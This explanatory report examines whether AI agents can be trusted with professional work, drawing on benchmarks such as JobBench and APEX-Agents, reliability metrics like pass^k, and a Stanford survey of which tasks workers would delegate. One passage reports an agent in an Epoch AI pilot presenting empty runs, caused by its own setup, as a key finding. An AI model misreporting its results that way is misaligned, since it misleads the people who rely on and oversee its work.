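# Can AI Agents Be Trusted with Complex Professional Work? Evidence from Occupational Benchmarks and Professionals' Expectations

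## AI agents, professional tasks and what trust requires

AI agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as files, a web browser and code. They now produce reports, spreadsheets, legal memos and designs from a written request and a folder of documents. Whether a professional can rely on such work depends on the technology, on who checks the result and how closely, and on how serious a mistake would be.

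*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a common way of scoring, built from work professionals want to delegate. In one task, an investigative reporter at a regional news outlet in Connecticut is preparing a front-page story on lead in drinking water and children's health. The reporter gives an agent five files: the editor's emailed instructions, lead readings from five city water systems between 2020 and 2024, the state's report on lead in children's blood, a factsheet on the water crisis in Newark, New Jersey, and notes from an interview with a doctor. The agent also has to find two federal documents on the web. It should return a memo of at most two pages, a workbook with three sheets of analysis, and a log that gives the source of at least fifteen claims.

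The files conflict. Investigators named water as a lead hazard in 0% of the homes they examined, yet Waterbury's water exceeded the federal action level of 15 parts per billion in both halves of 2023. The doctor reports a 30% rise in referrals, while statewide prevalence rose by about 66%. A stricter federal level of 10 parts per billion became final in October 2024 but does not yet apply to current monitoring. One column of the water data marks Hartford's 2024 readings as above 15 parts per billion, although they are 11.8 and 10.4. An agent that copies this column will produce a workbook that looks tidy but contains a false statement.

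The memo, the workbook and the log are the deliverables, which an editor, client or manager would receive. The work behind them is a recognised part of the job. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their duties, includes checking reference materials among the duties of reporters. Researchers often use O\*NET because it lets them tie a test task or survey question to something people do for a living.

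A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and rules for acting, so that the agent can open a PDF, run a calculation and save a workbook. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together. The scaffold can make a sizable difference. On JobBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9 out of 100 in Claude Code and 30.6 in OpenClaw. The boundary between chatbots and agents is not clear-cut. Many researchers see a spectrum, and *AI Agents That Matter* takes the same view.

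### Capability, consistency and detectable failure

Suppose the agent returns a good package on Monday. The reporter then knows that it can do the task, which is a matter of capability. Whether it would do as well on Tuesday, with the same files and the same request, is a matter of consistency. If Tuesday's package contains a wrong figure, it also matters a great deal whether anyone can tell. An agent can be strong on one of these three things and weak on another, though people often call all three "accuracy".

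Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured them separately. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on that task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because consistent failure is predictable, and a manager can work around a task that the agent never gets right.

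Consistency was low for every model Rabanser and colleagues tested. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose, but overall reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Overall reliability is an average that also includes how well agents handle rephrased requests and faulty tools, and how well they judge their own success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of doing a task. Neither benchmark consists of professional deliverables, and each was run with a single scaffold, so the figures don't transfer directly to a reporter's memo, although the distinction between the three properties does.

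To see whether failures are detectable, researchers asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Useful ratings need both calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, meaning that successes get higher ratings than failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user learns the overall risk but not which deliverables to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

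Human readers may not spot the failure either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The agent allowed the models under study too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have found the result plausible.

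Trust in an agent for this kind of work means justified reliance on it at a stated level of checking. The same agent can deserve trust at one level and not at another. An editor who prints the memo unread relies on the agent for everything. A reporter who traces all fifteen log entries back to their sources relies on it for much less and can accept a much worse agent, provided the tracing takes less time than the agent saves. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable if nobody reviews its output.

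### Ways of scoring

To grade a deliverable, researchers usually have professionals write a rubric, a set of pass-or-fail criteria that each check one thing. For example, one criterion is that the workbook puts the rise in Waterbury's lead level from 2020 to 2024 at about 31.6%. Rubrics contain errors too, such as a criterion for the reporter's task that requires the workbook to reproduce the faulty Hartford flags.

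Grading soon requires more checks than people can do by hand, so most of it is left to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against the rubric. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) needed about 125,000 verdicts to grade eight agents on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts, but wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that the experts had passed. If such errors occurred at random, a flawless deliverable with four criteria would still fail about 7% of the time (1 − 0.981⁴). The real figure is probably lower, since the judge made no mistakes on the 480 reference answers that experts had written.

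The most lenient way to score a deliverable is to report the share of criteria it meets. Developers like this rule because it registers partial progress. A stricter rule counts a deliverable as a success only if it meets every criterion. Vidgen and colleagues rank agents by this rule because they kept only criteria that a finished task must satisfy. Li and colleagues use a rule between these two, the chained rubric, which awards points for a group of criteria only if the deliverable meets all of them, so a correct number reached by a wrong inference earns no points.

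Other benchmarks compare whole deliverables. For GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI has experts compare the agent's deliverable with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. The score is the share of comparisons the agent wins or ties. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, judge whether a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Such comparisons are easy to understand, but Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that outsiders know little about how graders make them, including whether graders think like paying customers or judge by appearance. These two approaches can lead to very different judgments. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, a researcher named Sehwag gives the example of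 an attractive window design that nobody would buy because its dimensions are wrong.

All of these rules apply to one deliverable at a time, and repeated attempts need further measures:

- pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent completes on a single attempt.
- pass@k is the share that it completes at least once in k attempts.
- pass^k is the share that it completes on every one of k attempts.

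If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^k) is p^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate. Over three attempts, its pass@k is about 97% and its pass^k is 34.3%. The higher figure is relevant when a person will review several drafts and keep the best, but the lower one is closer to what matters when each customer gets one rebooking that nobody reviews.

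### One set of deliverables, several scores

An invented example shows how much a score can depend on the scoring rule. An agent attempts each of five assignments twice, producing ten deliverables, and a grader checks each deliverable against ten criteria.

| Assignment | Criteria met, first attempt | Criteria met, second attempt | Complete both times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 10 | 8 | No |
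| C | 8 | 10 | No |
| D | 10 | 8 | No |
| E | 8 | 8 | No |

The agent met 20 + 18 + 18 + 18 + 16 = 90 of the 100 criteria, or 90%. Five of the ten deliverables met all their criteria, so pass@1, averaged over the two attempts, is 50%. Only assignment A met all its criteria on both attempts, so pass^2 is 20%. Four of the five assignments succeeded at least once, so pass@2 is 80%. A vendor might advertise the 90% and a critic might cite the 20%, although both figures correctly describe the same results.

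The table doesn't show whether a client would accept the work. A client may well accept assignment B if the two unmet criteria concern headings, but if one of them is the Waterbury figure, meeting the other eight hardly matters.

Real results show a similar spread. Gemini 3 Flash led the APEX-Agents ranking in January 2026 with a pass@1 of 24.0%. It met 39.5% of criteria on average, and its pass@8 was 36.7% and its pass^8 was 13.4%. For a pass@1 of 24%, the formulas above give a pass@8 of about 89% and a pass^8 of practically zero. They are so far off because they describe one task, while a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Of the 480 tasks, the agent completed about 64 on all eight attempts, 112 on only some attempts, and 304 on none. The 112 are the difficult ones for a manager because one success on such a task is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

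### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the work

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the Epoch trial in which GPT-6 Astra misread its own blanks covered six models and eleven tasks from the organisation's daily work. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues caution that agents may be meeting the easier items, which is one reason not to conclude that only about a third of the work remains. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

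Rubric points aren't proportional to hours of work, either. In the reporter's task, setting up a log with the right five columns takes minutes, while deciding how to interpret the doctor's 30% requires a close reading of the state's report. One failed item can also undermine others that passed. A report on a badly designed experiment may have accurate charts and clear prose and still reach the wrong conclusion. In ordinary work, the deliverable also comes without a rubric score, so the person who receives it has to check all of it to find out which third is bad.

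Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a human employee had submitted it. However, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This matters when interpreting the average, because a test that drops tasks as agents master them will tend to show agents falling short. Newer models still fell short on the remaining tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

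Evidence on whether agents deserve trust comes from surveys of which tasks professionals would delegate to them, from benchmarks, and from analyses of how failed deliverables went wrong. Trials and observation in real workplaces also cover what self-contained test tasks leave out, such as a company's own policies and the discussions in which people work out what they want.

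## What professionals want to delegate and why they hesitate

Between January and May 2025, researchers at Stanford University asked 1,500 American workers which parts of their jobs they would like an AI agent to take over. The workers came from 104 occupations, including tax preparers, lawyers, editors and petroleum engineers, and together rated 844 tasks. A separate group of 52 AI specialists rated how well the agents of the time could do the same tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) combines both sets of ratings in a database called WORKBank. JobBench later drew on this database to decide what to test, so the reporter's assignment on lead in drinking water goes back to this survey.

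### Recruitment and questions

Shao and colleagues started with the 18,796 task statements in O\*NET. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to select both the occupations that mainly involve computers and the tasks that a person can finish on a computer. They also dropped tasks that people do less than once a month. These filters left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

The researchers recruited 1,060 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, 184 through the freelancing site Upwork, and 434 by word of mouth, using LinkedIn and flyers. They kept the 1,500 of these 1,678 people whose occupations had at least ten respondents. About half of the 104 occupations have twelve or fewer respondents.

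Each participant began with a short spoken interview of five open questions about what they do, which tasks take up their time, what software they use, how they do their three most time-consuming tasks, and how they imagine using AI. The researchers wanted people to have their real working day in mind before they rated anything. Participants then saw O\*NET tasks from their own occupation and skipped any they had never done, so that they wouldn't be guessing about other people's work.

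For each remaining task, participants first rated how much they would worry about losing their job if an AI could do the task, and how much they enjoyed doing it. They then rated their automation desire by answering a question that began "If an AI can do this task for you completely" and asked how much they would want it to. The possible answers were 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) and 5 (entirely).

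The question opens by stipulating that the AI system works, so a payroll clerk who has never seen one get a pay adjustment right can still answer 5. A high rating therefore shows roughly how little the worker would miss the task, not whether they trust any existing agent. The scale also lacks a neutral point, since someone who answers 3 already wants the task automated "moderately".

### What workers would hand over

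Shao and colleagues count workers as positive about automating a task if its average rating is above 3, which was true of 46.1% of tasks (389 of 844). Far fewer tasks drew enthusiasm, with only 7.11% (60) averaging 4 or more, while 6.16% (52) averaged 2 or less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the first figure as 46.1% of workers rather than tasks. The data don't support that claim, because a task can average 3.2 while several of the people who do it want no automation at all.

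Scheduling appointments with clients ranked highest, with tax preparers giving it the maximum rating of 5.00. Emergency dispatchers wanted help updating their contact files (4.67), payroll clerks wanted help correcting past pay (4.60), and statisticians wanted help putting their results into graphs and tables (4.50). At the low end, ticket agents wanted to keep tracing lost baggage themselves (1.50), and editors wanted to write their own text (1.60). Accountants gave a rating of 1.75 to preparing and examining financial records to assess their accuracy.

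Logistics analysts appear at both ends of the ratings, giving 4.33 to applying analytical methods to logistics operations and 1.50 to contacting potential vendors about materials. A question about their job as a whole would have missed this difference. Tedium doesn't fully explain the ratings. Librarians gave cataloguing 1.67 even though it is very repetitive, perhaps because they see it as the core of their profession.

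Participants who answered 3 or more could select several reasons. The most common, in 69.38% of these responses, was freeing up time for higher-value work. Repetitiveness and better-quality work were each selected in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. The quality figure again depends on the premise that the AI can do the task completely, so it is weak evidence of how good the drafts people were getting from AI in early 2025 were.

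Workers' desire to delegate also differed by sector. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about delegating only 17.1% of tasks. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious, but added, "No content creation."

Shao and colleagues compared these wishes with use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations with the highest average desire accounted for only 1.26% of use. The researchers interpret this as a sign of needs that don't yet appear in usage records, which may be right. But the share also depends on how many people work in those occupations, and a chatbot can't help much with scheduling if it can't access the office calendar.

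### Reasons for hesitation

In the spoken interviews, 28.0% of participants voiced fears, concerns or other negative feelings when asked how they envisioned using AI in their daily work. Of that group, 45.0% distrusted the accuracy, capability or reliability of AI systems, 23.0% feared for their jobs, and 16.3% cited a lack of human qualities in AI, such as a personal touch or creative control.

So about one participant in eight volunteered distrust (45.0% of 28.0% is 12.6%). Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a news article about the study, leaves out the 28.0% and reports that 45% expressed doubts, as if this were nearly half of everyone surveyed. But one in eight probably underestimates how many workers distrust AI, because nobody asked participants directly whether they trusted it, and people who had doubts may have talked about something else.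 Workers can also distrust AI and still use it. One who envisioned AI as a research assistant said, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy."

These percentages are also less reliable than the ratings because a language model, Claude 3 Opus, picked out relevant quotes from the transcripts, summarised them and grouped them by theme. The researchers then checked and merged the groups. The transcripts contain mistakes too. In one, an art director starts the day by looking through "all the tasks in the sauna", which must be Asana, a project management program.

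In the ratings, workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.284, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and of tasks whose automation made them worry about their jobs (−0.223). Both correlations are modest, and the one with enjoyment is slightly stronger. The worry about jobs has some basis. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reproduces in the *AI Index*, about a third of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, while 43% expected little or no change.

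### How much involvement people want to keep

Wanting help with a task is compatible with wanting to stay involved in it. To measure this, Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
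- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

The scale runs in the opposite direction to the levels for self-driving cars, where a higher number means a more capable machine. No level is inherently better than another, and H1 may be right for backing up a website.

Equal partnership (H3) was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post about the study, gives 35.6% for H2, 16.3% for H4 and 1.9% for H1. Editors were the only occupation where H5 was the most common choice. These percentages are shares of occupations, although Stanford HAI presents them as shares of respondents.

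The researchers call these the levels that workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively" if an AI system were to assist. A lawyer who chooses H3 may like the idea of a partnership, or may expect the agent to write a poor brief if left alone. Participants imagined an AI that can do everything when they rated their desire for automation, but one that assists when they used the agency scale, so the same person can want to hand off a task and still expect to supervise it.

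Workers and specialists chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers chose a higher level than the specialists thought necessary, and for 16.4% they went two levels higher, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. For example, financial examiners mostly chose H4 where the specialists mostly chose H1, and lawyers chose H3 where the specialists chose H2.

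For the remaining 25.6% of tasks, workers chose less human involvement than the specialists did. Aerospace engineers, for instance, mostly chose H3, while the specialists chose H5. Researchers and journalists have mainly discussed the tasks where workers want more involvement than they need. The tasks where workers want less may matter more to anyone worried about unreliable output, because people might hand them over with too little checking.

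### Four zones of desire and capability

The specialists rated capability from their general knowledge of agents, and nobody ran an agent on the 844 tasks. Of the 52 specialists, 25 were PhD students, 12 were postdocs or professors, and 15 worked in industry. At least two specialists rated each task, and tasks whose ratings were too far apart got further reviews.

Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.539 for capability and 0.511 for the level of human involvement. The formula is

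α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that the raters agree no more than they would by chance. At 0.539, the specialists disagreed about 46% as much as chance alone would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.8 as the standard for firm conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. A capability rating in WORKBank is an informed opinion that another informed person might well not share.

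Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones by combining these ratings with the workers' wishes.

| Zone | Desire | Capability | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% | Tax preparers: schedule appointments with clients |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% | Logistics analysts: contact vendors about available materials |
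| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% | Monitor budgets |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% | Ticket agents: trace lost baggage |

The budget example comes from Stanford HAI. For the other three zones, Wladawsky-Berger names typical occupations. The table lists the tasks from those occupations with the most extreme desire ratings, so they probably belong in the zones shown. The zones also use a lower cutoff for high desire than the 46.1% figure does. The two high-desire zones together hold 55.8% of tasks, so they must include some with an average rating of 3 or below.

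The specialists rated capability as high for 74.8% of the tasks in early 2025. In APEX-Agents, even the best agent of January 2026 completed only about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt. These figures are hard to reconcile, but they don't directly contradict each other, because the APEX-Agents tasks were harder than most of those in O\*NET, and their writers could test them on leading agents and make them harder. Still, a "green light" means only that workers would like to delegate a task and a few specialists thought it feasible.

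Workers' desire to have a task automated was only weakly correlated with AI's ability to do it (a rank correlation of 0.17). Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match start-ups from Y Combinator, an investor in young technology companies, to the tasks their products might serve. They found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, which they call a critical mismatch. But those zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks, so an even spread of start-ups would give almost the same result. Founders seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes.

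### How solid the averages are

An average rating is informative about a task only if the people who do it roughly agree, and in WORKBank they mostly don't. Shao and colleagues fitted a model that adjusts for participants' age, education, experience, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. The task accounted for 5% of the remaining variation in desire ratings (a variance of 0.066, compared with 1.254 not tied to the task). Two payroll clerks rating the same duty can therefore differ nearly as much as a payroll clerk and an editor rating two different ones.

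Averaging over many raters would reduce the effect of individual differences, but the 1,678 original participants supplied only 7,016 ratings, or about eight per task at most. With eight raters, the variance from individual differences falls to 1.254 ÷ 8, or about 0.157, which is still more than twice the variance between tasks. By this rough calculation, only about 30% of the variation in the task averages reflects the tasks themselves, and the rest depends on who happened to answer.

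Small samples make the top and bottom of the ranking especially unreliable. Ten emergency dispatchers took part, but an average of 4.67 from whole-number ratings means that only three, six or nine of them rated the task. Noise from such small samples also makes extreme averages more common, so the true share of tasks with a desire rating of 4 or more is probably below 7.11%.

To check their results, the researchers repeated the analysis on 238 tasks on which raters agreed and whose average ratings were far from the overall mean. The task's share of the variation rose to 40.5%, but selecting tasks this way guaranteed some of that rise. The zones kept roughly the same proportions, with 41.6% of the selected tasks in the Green Light zone, which is more reassuring. People would gladly give up filing and scheduling but not creative work or dealing with clients. This broad pattern also recurs across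 many occupations, so it deserves more confidence than the rank of any single task.

The sample is another concern. By sector, it resembles the American workforce fairly well, but it is younger, and people who answer online surveys for money may be more at ease with software than their colleagues. The researchers had to rely largely on participants to report their occupations truthfully, and one participant listed as an aerospace engineer was a final-year undergraduate. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may have held back for fear of surveillance or of losing their jobs. People with more than ten years in their occupation gave ratings 0.23 points higher than those with one or two years, other things being equal. That gap is almost as large as the typical variation between tasks (a standard deviation of 0.26).

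The capability ratings are the most outdated, because the specialists gave them before any of the agents that Epoch AI tested in late 2026 existed. They rated mathematicians and aerospace engineers as occupations where continuous human involvement was essential, and one mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". The same questions would probably get different answers now. What professionals want to delegate can also change, in either direction, once they have seen rather than imagined an agent doing part of their job.

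### Later evidence on delegation

Usage records show how people divide work with AI in practice. In January 2025, users told the model to complete a task by itself in 41% of Claude.ai conversations and worked on the task with it in 55%, according to figures from Anthropic in Stanford HAI's *AI Index*. By August delegation had overtaken collaboration, 49% to 47%, but in November collaboration was ahead again, 52% to 45%. Many of these conversations are unrelated to anyone's job, but the pattern is consistent with the WORKBank answers, in which few occupations favoured full automation and few rejected help.

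*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person judged one scenario from each of nine areas of life, including travel, health, personal finance and work. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than professional tasks or anything to do with physical or mental health.

This reluctance about work is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants weren't selected by profession, and each saw only one of the five workplace scenarios, which may have been unrelated to their job. By contrast, WORKBank participants had done every task they rated.

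Wheeler and colleagues measured trust, which the WORKBank desire question sets aside. People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task, or expected it to save them money, and less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy worries varied a lot across areas of life but were not associated with the wish to automate once the researchers controlled for the other factors. These are correlations, so trust may lead people to delegate, or people who want to be rid of a task may talk themselves into trusting the agent.

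In their written answers, participants often favoured what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the task while a person stays involved, monitors the work or makes the final decision. The researchers argue that doing the work and having authority over it are separate, and the Human Agency Scale doesn't capture this distinction well because it combines both in a single rating. A lawyer might want an agent to research and draft a whole memo but still insist on reading every word before it goes out. The lawyer would have very little involvement in the drafting but complete control over the result, so it isn't obvious whether to rate the task H2 or H4.

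How much delegating work to AI would change a professional's week depends on how they spend their time. Before writing the APEX-Agents tasks, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers, with an average of 10.8 years' experience, how they spent theirs. Core professional work took up 47.4%, meetings 14.3%, communication 13.5% and administration 10.5%. The respondents reported only on their time, not on AI or delegation.

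The scheduling and record-keeping that WORKBank participants most wanted to delegate would fall mainly under administration. Lawyers spend 11.1% of their working time on administration, about 12.5% on legal research (24.9% of the half of their time that goes on core work), and another 8% on drafting documents, reports and memos. Analysts spend about 11% of their time on financial modelling. An agent that handled every administrative chore would therefore save these professionals less time than one they could trust with research and drafting, where mistakes are harder to spot and have worse consequences.

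## JobBench, a test built from work professionals want delegated

Li and colleagues published JobBench in May 2026 with 130 tasks from 35 occupations, each based on a duty in the WORKBank survey. The tasks are mainly research, checking and drafting rather than scheduling.

In an April post introducing an earlier version of JobBench, Li and colleagues argued that benchmarks built around economic value measure how much of a job AI can take away, while theirs measures how much it can give back. They said professionals most want to hand off the tedious, error-prone preparation for the work they care about, such as reconciling contradictory records or tracing citations from case to case, while the person would still do the deciding and advocating.

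### Choosing the duties

Li and colleagues selected occupations whose WORKBank ratings averaged above 3 on the five-point scale and ranked them by the total wages American employers pay in each. Within those occupations, they kept duties that also averaged above 3, that people do digitally, and that a grader could score. Economic value therefore still shapes JobBench, even though the paper presents the benchmark as an alternative to tests that start from economic value. A duty in a small or badly paid occupation is unlikely to appear, even if everyone in that occupation wants to delegate it.

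The cut-off is also low, at "moderately" on the survey's scale. The paper's appendix shows four tasks in full, and the duties behind them were rated 4.00 (reporters checking reference materials), 3.80 (web administrators watching for intrusions), 3.50 (data entry keyers comparing records with source documents) and 3.17 (lawyers studying statutes and decisions). WORKBank averages come from few raters, so a different handful of lawyers could easily have rated their duty below the cut-off. "Work professionals want delegated" describes the benchmark as a whole better than it describes any one task.

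### Building the tasks

Li and colleagues recruited professionals through Prolific and Upwork. The Prolific pool averaged 26.5 people per occupation, and on Upwork they considered only freelancers with a job success rate above 90%. The professionals sketched a scenario for each task, including its difficulties, its deliverables and the standards a good answer should meet. AI tools then helped expand these sketches into instructions, reference files and rubrics. The benchmark has 502 reference files in 17 formats, mostly data tables, PDFs and Excel workbooks. Each task has 3.9 files on average and at most 15.

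The 130 tasks are split evenly between a main set and an easy set. Easy tasks need no web search and contain fewer conflicts between files. All their files come from the real world, whereas 51.7% of the main set's files come from public records and the researchers synthesised the rest. The harder tasks are therefore more artificial, but synthesised files have the advantage that whoever plants a conflict in them knows how it should be resolved.

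The rubrics contain 4,631 criteria, or about 36 per task. Each criterion had to make sense on its own and name something checkable, precisely enough that two graders couldn't reasonably disagree. Li and colleagues found that ambiguous wording was the main reason LLM judges disagreed about the same answer.

Every candidate task then went through three checks:

- An auditing agent compared the instructions with the files, judged whether the task was professionally plausible, and looked for mistakes in the rubrics.
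- Annotators polished the instructions and removed weak rubrics.
- Several agents attempted the task several times, and it survived only if their runs, taken together, passed more than 90% of its rubrics.

About 71% of candidates passed all three. Some mistakes went undetected, including the criterion that requires the reporter's workbook to repeat the faulty Hartford flags.

### A settlement offer for six holiday rentals

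The main set has one task for lawyers. The agent plays a property lawyer in North Carolina whose clients rent out six houses to holidaymakers in the town of Millbrook. In May 2025 the town passed an ordinance that requires owners to live in the homes they rent out, caps rentals at 90 nights a year, limits the whole town to 25 permits, and bans short-term rentals in the R-1 zone. Owners had 180 days to wind down, with no exemption for established businesses. Three of the six houses kept operating after the deadline of 28 November, and each now accrues fines of $500 a day.

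The Town Attorney has offered a settlement. Most of the houses would get three-year transitional permits for 120 nights a year, and the town would waive the fines if the clients sign by 31 January 2026. One client, Sandra Whitfield, has said privately that she might sell her houses if it makes financial sense.

The agent receives the settlement letter, a database with eight tables of property and financial records, and two documents on how other places regulate short-term rentals. It has to find a court opinion and a law review article on the web. It should return a memo of at most six pages on whether to accept the settlement, a table comparing the rules in three jurisdictions, and a counter-proposal to send to the town.

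The most important conflict is between the Town Attorney's letter and the case it relies on, *Hignell-Stark v. City of New Orleans*, a 2022 federal appeals court decision. The decision partly helps Millbrook, because the court rejected the owners' claim that New Orleans had taken their property. But the court also struck down a New Orleans residency rule much like Millbrook's, because it discriminated against owners from other states. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, states and towns may not discriminate against interstate commerce. An agent that trusts the letter's account of the case will miss the clients' best argument. The agent should also say that the decision is persuasive but not binding in North Carolina, because it comes from the Fifth Circuit and North Carolina is in the Fourth, which has not addressed the question.

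The letter also cites two cases in which cities gave businesses a fixed time to close. Both cases involved other kinds of business and periods longer than 180 days, so the agent has to judge whether they apply to houses with mortgages of $198,000 to $385,000.

Another problem is that the offer would require the clients to drop their claims "with prejudice", which means they could never bring them again. They would give up an argument that might invalidate the whole ordinance in return for three years of permits. A careful lawyer would propose dismissal without prejudice and a tolling agreement, which pauses the legal deadlines while the two sides negotiate.

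The remaining difficulties are in the database. The offer excludes the house at 77 Seaside Terrace because it is in zone R-1, but one table shows that the house once had a valid permit, which may make the exclusion arbitrary. The agent also has to work out the financial stakes. By 10 December, each of the three houses had accumulated $6,000 in fines over 12 days. By 31 January, after 64 days, the total rises to $32,000 per house, or $96,000 altogether. One house earned about $67,860 a year after costs as a holiday rental but would bring in $33,600 before costs from a long-term tenant.

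The instructions help the agent more than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues say one challenge is that the agent must think of the *Penn Central* test by itself. American courts use this three-part test to decide whether a regulation amounts to taking someone's property. But the instructions name *Penn Central* twice and direct the agent to read an article about it. They also require it to deal with the excluded house and preserve the clients' right to sue. A lawyer with only the letter and the files would have more to work out.

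The rubrics also don't check the income each house would earn under the 120-night cap, which the instructions ask for, or what the lawyer advises about 77 Seaside Terrace, so a memo could get both wrong and still earn full marks.

### Scoring the lawyer's memo

The score for a JobBench task is

s = Σ(w · z) ÷ Σw

where w is the weight of a chained rubric and z is 1 if the deliverable meets every criterion in it and 0 if it misses even one. The benchmark score is the average of s over all tasks.

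The lawyer's task has eight chained rubrics worth six points each, with 33 criteria between them. Suppose an agent does good work but leaves a few gaps:

| Chained rubric | Criteria met | What is wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines on three houses | 3 of 4 | No projection to 31 January | 0 |
| Table of three jurisdictions | 3 of 5 | One jurisdiction's fines are wrong | 0 |
| Longer transition period | 3 of 4 | No specific number of years | 0 |
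| Tolling agreement | 4 of 4 | Nothing | 6 |
| *Penn Central* test | 4 of 4 | Nothing | 6 |
| Commerce Clause argument | 3 of 4 | Fourth Circuit not mentioned | 0 |
| Dismissal with prejudice | 4 of 4 | Nothing | 6 |
| 180-day wind-down | 3 of 4 | No contrast with a milder ordinance | 0 |

The agent met 27 of the 33 criteria, or 82%, but its score is 18 ÷ 48, or 37.5%. It failed two criteria because of the wrong fines, since one requires an accurate table overall and another requires accurate fines.

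This rule makes sense where the steps of an argument depend on each other, but it is harsher where a chained rubric bundles separate facts. The comparison table covers seven kinds of rule in three jurisdictions, so one wrong entry can cancel the credit for 20 right ones. An answer that leaves out the Fourth Circuit also loses as much credit as one that never tells the clients that the fines could reach $96,000.

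A JobBench score therefore gives only a loose idea of how many criteria an agent meets. If every chained rubric had four criteria and the same weight, an agent scoring 45.9% could have met as few as 46% of the criteria (none in the rubrics it failed) or as many as 86% (all but one in each rubric it failed). The score is not comparable with the 65% in Epoch's trial, which was an average share of rubric items. EvalScope's *job bench*, a version of the test for an outside evaluation toolkit, reports two figures, the weighted score and the unweighted share of chained rubrics passed.

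The paper's LLM judge was Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheap model from xAI. It grades text extracted from the deliverables and is given images only when a rubric calls for visual evidence, so it mostly ignores layout. Li and colleagues found that its scores differed from Claude Opus 4.5's by at most 0.7 points, while a full run cost about $2 instead of around $40. This shows that the two models agree on average, but not that a practising lawyer would agree with either.

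### Results in May 2026

Li and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model and scaffold on the main set. Each agent had an hour per task, worked without human help, and used the highest reasoning effort its model and scaffold offered by default. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored highest with 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 42.7% and GPT-5.4 with 38.9%, both in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold.

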